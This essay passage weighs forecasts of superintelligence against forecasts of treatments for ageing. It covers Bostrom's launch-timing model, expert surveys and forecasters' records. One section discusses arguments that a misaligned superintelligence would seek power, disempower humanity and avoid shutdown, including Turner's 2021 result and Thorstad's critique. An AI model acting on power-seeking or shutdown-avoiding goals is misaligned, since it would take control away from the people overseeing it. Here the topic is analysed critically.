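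Several LessWrong readers objected that Bostrom barely examines progress on ageing without superintelligence. He accepts that such progress could change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety research in great detail. In his basic model, even doubling people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years lengthens the best wait in the 50% case from 9.4 to 15 years and nearly halves the risk at launch.

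Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful, but that progress has been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, but gave no number. The readers' criticism is fair, but no treatment has yet slowed human ageing, so nobody has much basis for a high estimate either.

### How likely is catastrophe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposite forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can't choose the goals of the AI systems they train, and that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would take the resources people need to live. They think everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They want a global ban with no end date, though Bostrom says they seem to favour building superintelligence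 eventually, after a very long delay.

Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, as people always have. But under his own model, it would be best never to launch if the risk were 99% and safety research made no progress. At that level of risk, he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares much more about the odds than about ethics. Their forecast would clearly be wrong if someone built a superintelligence and people survived, but if it is right, nobody will be left to confirm it.

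Some philosophers doubt the arguments for catastrophe. One common argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with badly chosen goals would try to get enough of it to disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that finding power useful is very different from seeking it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Supporters of the argument need to show that AI systems will care so little about people that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity.

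Thorstad discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and replied that its aim would be to reduce suffering. He concludes that AI trained on a wide range of human writing is unlikely to misinterpret a goal so badly. The reply is decent evidence that the model can recognise what people want, but weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own, because a system can identify the right answer without being motivated by it.

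Thorstad also criticizes a mathematical version of the argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple model, most possible sets of goals favour avoiding shutdown, because staying on keeps more options open. Thorstad replies that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, yet it isn't just luck that he would help her. Training makes some goals much more likely than others, so we can learn little about which goals an AI will have by counting the possible ones.

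These are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, so a reader who agrees with him still has no number to put in Bostrom's formula.

### Who gets the treatment, and when

In Bostrom's calculation, everyone gets the same 1,400 years. One LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them. Average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. Even that average is misleading, because everyone else would share the risk of extinction and gain nothing. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people could control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could make a longer life a harm.

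New treatments have usually taken years or decades to reach the world's poor. Drug combinations that control HIV came into use in 1996, and American AIDS deaths fell by nearly half the following year. The drugs cost over $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001 an Indian company offered them for $350 a year, but at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 people in poorer countries were taking them, around 7% of those in urgent need. Worldwide, AIDS deaths kept rising until about 2004. The hepatitis B vaccine became available in the early 1980s, but only about 30% of the world's infants received it in 2000. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose by the end of 2021, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries.

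The first CRISPR-based medicine went on sale in the United States at $2.2 million per patient. A superintelligence might make treatments much cheaper to produce, and a simple pill would spread faster than a therapy that needs a hospital. But HIV drugs were cheap to make years before most patients got them. Patents, a lack of money and weak health systems caused much of the delay, and better science alone would not remove those obstacles.

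Delays matter most to people who are already old. An 80-year-old American man has a 44% chance of living another ten years and a 6% chance of living another twenty, by the same Gompertz values. For a 60-year-old, the chances are 86% and 61%. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and the first treatment took ten years to develop and test, most men who are 80 today would die before it was available, even in the United States.

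About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would lead to a treatment that reached everyone, delaying it by a year could result in up to 62 million more deaths. Getting an existing treatment to everyone a year sooner would save about as many people as inventing it a year sooner. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so a year's delay would prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the treatment had only a 50% chance of working and reaching people, a reduction of about 0.4 points would be enough.

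## What forecasters' records and present forecasts show

### The charge of wishful thinking

Forecasters who expect a cure for ageing usually expect it in time to save themselves, and critics often treat this as a sign of wishful thinking. Michael Shermer, who publishes Skeptic magazine, made this criticism in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, after speaking at a singularity conference in October 2011. He wrote that he becomes suspicious whenever a prophet "writes himself and his generation into the forecast", and that for once he would like to hear a prophet predict the great event for the year 7510.

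The science journalist John Horgan was harsher in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He called the singularity movement a cult and wondered whether Kurzweil was promoting it to sell books, courses and supplements. He also pointed out that the human genome had produced few treatments in the ten years since scientists announced its first draft, and that drugs for Alzheimer's disease kept failing. This is the stronger part of his argument, because it would count against a forecast of imminent immortality even if the forecaster had nothing to gain.

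This suspicion is known as the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people expect the technologies they hope for to arrive just before they die. In the 1990s, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to expect the technology at about the time they turned 70. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar, and Kevin Kelly named the law after them in 2007.

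Some well-known forecasters of longer life fit the law. Alex Comfort turned 70 in 1990, the year by which he expected a proven way to extend vigorous life. De Grey will be 73 in 2036, and Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032. When asked whether he would live to see ageing abolished, de Grey replied that "the chances are not bad at all", according to *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*. But Stine promised endless life only to people born after 2000, and the RAND panel's median date for controlling ageing was 2020, when Olaf Helmer would have been 110.

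A few famous cases can't test the law, because people remember the ones that fit. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University and Kaj Sotala tested it on 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Where they knew a predictor's age, they compared the predicted date with the year that person could expect to die. If the law were true, many of the dates would fall shortly before the predictor's expected death, but they found no such pattern.

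They found instead that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom (2016) also note in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. That distance suits forecasters of any age because it is near enough to interest people but too far away to check soon.

The result may not apply to forecasts of longer life, because all the predictions were about AI, and someone who forecasts an end to ageing has more to gain personally from an early date. Collections of AI predictions also draw on a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned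 by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. People who think human-level AI is 300 years away also rarely publish a date, so published dates would lean towards the near future even without wishful thinking.

Proving that a forecaster had a motive would not make the forecast false. Suppose someone gives a breakthrough a 20% chance and then hears an expert predict it. If the expert would have predicted it 90% of the time when it was coming and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the chance rises to 27%. If wishful thinking would have led the expert to predict it 90% of the time either way, the chance stays at 20%. A purely wishful forecast is therefore not evidence for or against the breakthrough. Hope also can't explain every early date, because some of the people who expect superintelligence soonest, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, fear it.

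Shermer adds that we should assume our own generation isn't special. This is a reasonable starting point, but demographers estimate that about 7% of all the people ever born are alive now, so it wouldn't be astonishing if something unprecedented happened in our lifetimes. Counting people not yet born would lower that figure. Shermer's own forecast, that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, already looks much worse than Kurzweil's date of 2029.

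### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, and graders disagree enormously about them:

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil (2010) | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct |
| Volunteers recruited by Armstrong (2013) | 172 for 2009 | About half correct |
| Volunteers recruited by Armstrong (2020) | 105 for 2019 | More than half plainly false |
| A critic who writes a software blog | Wikipedia's list | 7% correct |

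The predictions for 2009 and 2019 come from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 of the 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. The 86% figure combines the first two groups, and "essentially correct" includes predictions that came true a year or two late.

Much of the gap comes from which predictions people grade. The chapter on 2009 contains many modest statements about portable computers and wireless networks, which raise the average. Wikipedia's list draws on several books and favours striking claims, which are more likely to fail. It also makes sense that the predictions for 2009 did better than those for 2019, since ten years ahead is easier to predict than twenty.

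Grading rules explain much of the rest. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition was on sale by then, but nearly everyone still typed. A grader who checks whether the technology existed might give him credit, but one who checks whether it produced most text would not. Scores also depend on whether graders split up long predictions. If each part of a three-part prediction has an independent 80% chance of being right, a grader who scores the parts separately will find 80% correct on average, while one who requires all three to be right will pass only about 51% of such predictions.

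These percentages don't measure how much Kurzweil knew that others didn't. A forecaster could score 100% by predicting only that computers will get faster. A fairer test would compare each prediction with what informed people expected at the time. On that test, his best forecast may be human-level AI by 2029, which he published when many experts thought it was a century away or impossible.

His medical forecasts have done much worse than his computing forecasts, the same split that Albright found in Kahn and Wiener's list. The partial exceptions are medical forecasts that are really about computers. He expected watches that monitor their wearers' health by 2019, and millions of people now own one. But his forecast of a life span above 100 by the same year failed. He also expected bioengineered treatments to have greatly reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009. The American death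 rate from heart disease did fall by about 30% in the ten years to 2009, but mostly because of ordinary drugs, less smoking and better emergency care. Although he was close on the outcome, the fall gives little support to his forecast that biotechnology will end ageing, because bioengineered treatments did not cause most of it.

Critics of old forecasts can make mistakes too. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, and people still cite this as a famous failure. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied the quotation as soon as the article appeared and later called it "made up". In 1961 Minsky, then 33, had written that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". That forecast was far more cautious, though it hadn't come true by the time he died in 2016.

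### What AI researchers expect

Surveys are less open to selective memory because the organisers record everyone's answers in advance. Müller and Bostrom ran an early one in 2012 and 2013, inviting about 550 people, of whom 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 there would be a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such a machine appearing, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The most-cited AI scientists in the sample were more cautious. Their median date for the first machine was 2050, and their median chance of machines greatly surpassing humans within the following 30 years was 50%.

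The research group AI Impacts has run a larger series since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses almost the same questions as the earlier rounds, so the answers are comparable. These surveys use a harder target, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

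| Survey | Researchers | Target | Median year for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | Every task | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Every task | 2042 | 18 |

The median forecast moved 17 years closer between 2022 and 2024. Good forecasters revise their forecasts often, but outsiders shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Two large revisions in a row towards earlier dates suggest researchers were too slow to react to what AI could already do. The newest answers in this series are two years old, and AI has improved a lot since then.

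The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so many respondents can't have had a settled view. The sample is also weak, because only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts contacted, who had published in six leading venues, answered. Portfolio points out that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

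This probably makes the medians later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but their careers and shares also depend on the technology.

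In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

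The institute asked for those dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of reaching this point by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and would reach an even chance in about 2057.

Between 1 and 9 October, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about when AI would be able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought it already existed or would within five years. The poll was small, and its target was easier than the institute's, because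 an AI can do many tasks well and still fall short of the institute's standard in most occupations. Only 6% thought that superintelligence already existed.

The earliest dates come from specialists in forecasting AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their dates because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so their new forecast depends heavily on a measurement that METR considers uncertain.

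### Who underestimated AI

Many short-range forecasts can already be scored, unlike long-range ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

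| Forecast | Expected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
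| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast missed by the most. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer in the December 2024 survey was 2054, about 30 years away, but the event happened in less than two years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86.

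*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the problems by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI has since solved the problem, which gives the optimistic quarter Brier scores of 0.04 or lower and the pessimistic quarter 0.49 or higher, where lower is better. The median hid this wide disagreement among people with similar expertise.

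Todd blames his errors partly on treating test scores as if they rose in a straight line. On many tests, equal steps of progress multiply the score by the same amount until it nears the top, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects 4% to become 6% will guess far too low. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

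Several of the misses in the table reflect a single surprise and aren't independent evidence, because test scores and sales rise together when models improve. The most aggressive forecasts weren't too slow overall. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, although it underestimated revenue. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

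A good short-range record is little help in choosing a long-range forecaster, because people can agree about next year's models and still disagree about whether progress will then keep accelerating. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected machines to match humans by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a similar result for a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival. Superforecasters and specialists had disagreed sharply about the long-run risks but were almost equally accurate on short-run questions, and individual forecasters failed to beat simple algorithms.

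### Medical experts on a drug for ageing

In 2001 RAND researchers working for the American Medicare programme asked panels of medical experts about possible breakthroughs over the next 20 years. The panel on cancer and the biology of ageing considered a "compound that extends life span" by reproducing in people some of the effect of a low-calorie diet in rodents (Goldman, Hurd and colleagues, *Health Status and Medical Treatment of the Future Elderly*, 2003). The panel expected it to add 10 to 20 years of life, with the extra years as healthy as those between 20 and 50, and to cost about a dollar a day. Its members put the chance at 0–15% within ten years and 0–50% within twenty.

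The deadline passed in 2021 without such a drug. According to *The longevity dividend*, no drug has yet greatly extended both lifespan and healthy life in humans. Researchers are still working out which candidates deserve a long trial. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* suggests giving healthy middle-aged adults metformin, canagliflozin or low-dose rapamycin for a year to see whether any of them changes the blood as life-extending drugs do in mice.

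Goldman and colleagues published only the range, so nobody can tell whether a typical panel member said 5% or 45%. The panel also thought people might have to take the compound for more than 30 years before it started to help. If so, even an effective drug introduced in 2010 could not have been shown to work by 2021.

Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, later asked new panels to grade the forecasts about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. They judged 15 of 17 close to correct or at least right in direction. They didn't have the resources to grade the panel on cancer and ageing, but its forecasts can now be compared with events:

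| Treatment | Chance by 2011 | Chance by 2021 | Situation in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telomerase inhibitors, to stop cancer cells dividing | 50–60% | 100% if they work, otherwise 0% | None approved |
| Vaccines that treat cancer | 0–10% | 10–20% | A few, with modest benefits |
| Drugs that imitate oestrogen's benefits, for everyone | 50% | 90% | Used by some women only |
| Drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply | 70–100% | 70–100%, or 0% if they fail | Widely used, but rarely a cure |
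| Insulin-sensitizing drugs to prevent diabetes | 50% | 65% | Rarely used for prevention |
| A compound that improves cognition | 0–5% | 20% | None |
| A compound that extends life | 0–15% | 0–50% | None |

The panel was too optimistic about cancer and hormones, where it knew of promising drugs, and more realistic about ageing. If we take the middle of each range for 2011, its average Brier score is about 0.12 when the drugs that attack a tumour's blood supply count as a success. The panel expected those drugs to cure 10–50% of advanced cancers, and if they count as a failure for falling short of that, the score is about 0.22. Either score is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, mainly because the panel gave low odds to the cancer vaccines and to the compounds for cognition and long life.

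The official grade of 15 out of 17 needs the same caution as Kurzweil's 86%. Under Shekelle and Goldman's rules, an unlikely breakthrough that hadn't happened counted as close to correct if researchers were still working on it. The Alzheimer's panel gave none of its five breakthroughs more than a 40% chance, and none had happened, so its low expectations earned it a good average Brier score of 0.13. The heart panel's worst forecast was a 100% chance that magnetic resonance scans would replace the usual way of imaging the heart's arteries. They didn't, so that forecast gets the maximum penalty of 1.

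Modern medical experts have been less optimistic about ageing than RAND's 1964 panel or Comfort in 1970. But their estimates ranged as high as 50%, which suggests that some expected the results in rodents to carry over to people fairly soon.

### Forecasts of 150 and of escape velocity

Statistical forecasts give much lower odds of record-breaking ages than prediction platforms do. Pearce and Raftery estimated a 13% chance that anyone would reach 130 by 2100, whereas the odds on the prediction market mentioned earlier were 64% that somebody born before 2001 would reach 150. Both figures can be reasonable, because Pearce and Raftery assumed no change in death rates at extreme ages, while the market's odds depend on a new treatment for ageing. The 64% is also weaker evidence than a market price usually is, because most of the forecasters will not live to see the question settled unless medicine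 improves enormously.

Escape velocity could be settled much sooner if a forecasting question defined it properly. In the American table cited earlier, remaining life expectancy is 21.79 years for men of 60 and 21.04 for men of 61. The following year's table would have to show at least 21.79 years for men of 61, a gain of 0.75 years at that age in one year.

A question about only one year could still give a false result. American life expectancy at 65 rose by about 0.6 years in 2023, mostly because fewer people died of COVID-19. That was close to the threshold, even though no one had found a treatment for ageing. A good question would require the gain to continue for perhaps ten years and would exclude recovery from a war or epidemic.

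### Whether faster AI should raise the odds on longer life

Anyone who thinks superintelligence would help to end ageing should raise their odds of longer life when superintelligence looks nearer. How much to raise them depends on how likely a superintelligence would be to succeed. So if almost everyone underestimated AI, it only partly follows that they are underestimating longer life too.

Suppose that someone doubles their estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2045, from 30% to 60%. They also think there is a 5% chance that ageing will be under control by 2065 if superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2045. Their overall chance of control by 2065 changes like this:

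| Chance of success if superintelligence arrives by 2045 | Overall chance before | Overall chance after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.5% | 8% |
| 40% | 15.5% | 26% |
| 80% | 27.5% | 50% |

Todd's results are strong evidence for revising the estimated chance of superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about which row is right. A supporter could argue that experts who failed to foresee AI's success in mathematics will probably fail to foresee its success in biology, since both failures would come from underestimating the same technology. This argument has some merit, especially for designing proteins or finding patterns in existing data. It is weaker for treatments for ageing, because they have to work in people, whereas computers can check a proof in hours.

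Researchers have recently been too pessimistic about AI, while forecasters of ageing treatments have been too optimistic since the 1960s. Correcting for these errors means expecting AI sooner and ageing treatments later than each group forecasts. This correction could be wrong, because a field's bias can reverse. Muehlhauser found that many early AI researchers were far too optimistic, and that most had become cautious by the mid-1970s. Their successors then underestimated deep learning. The bias in ageing forecasts could reverse too, but that would probably begin with a treatment that clearly works in people.

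Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has described how a forecaster can be right about AI and wrong about medicine. In 2016 he predicted that computers would take over radiologists' work within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him admitting that this was "way early". AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals ordered more scans because readings were cheaper. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans, while most radiologists do much more than that. Forecasters could make the same mistake about ageing if they assume that medical research is mainly a matter of having ideas.

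*AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* makes the distinction for the whole economy, arguing that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right but that the predicted transformation of daily life hasn't come yet. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to reason similarly. The institute asks them to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating among experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, despite remarkable progress in AI.

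Earlier superintelligence could also shorten lives. Portfolio reports that in the surveys that moved the median date for machines outperforming people at every task from 2047 to 2042, the median estimated chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 5% to 10%. If the 40% in the table leaves out this danger, and such a catastrophe would prevent any treatment, a 10% risk lowers the overall chance from 26% to about 24%. A 50% risk would lower it to 14%, slightly less than it was before the forecasts for superintelligence moved earlier.
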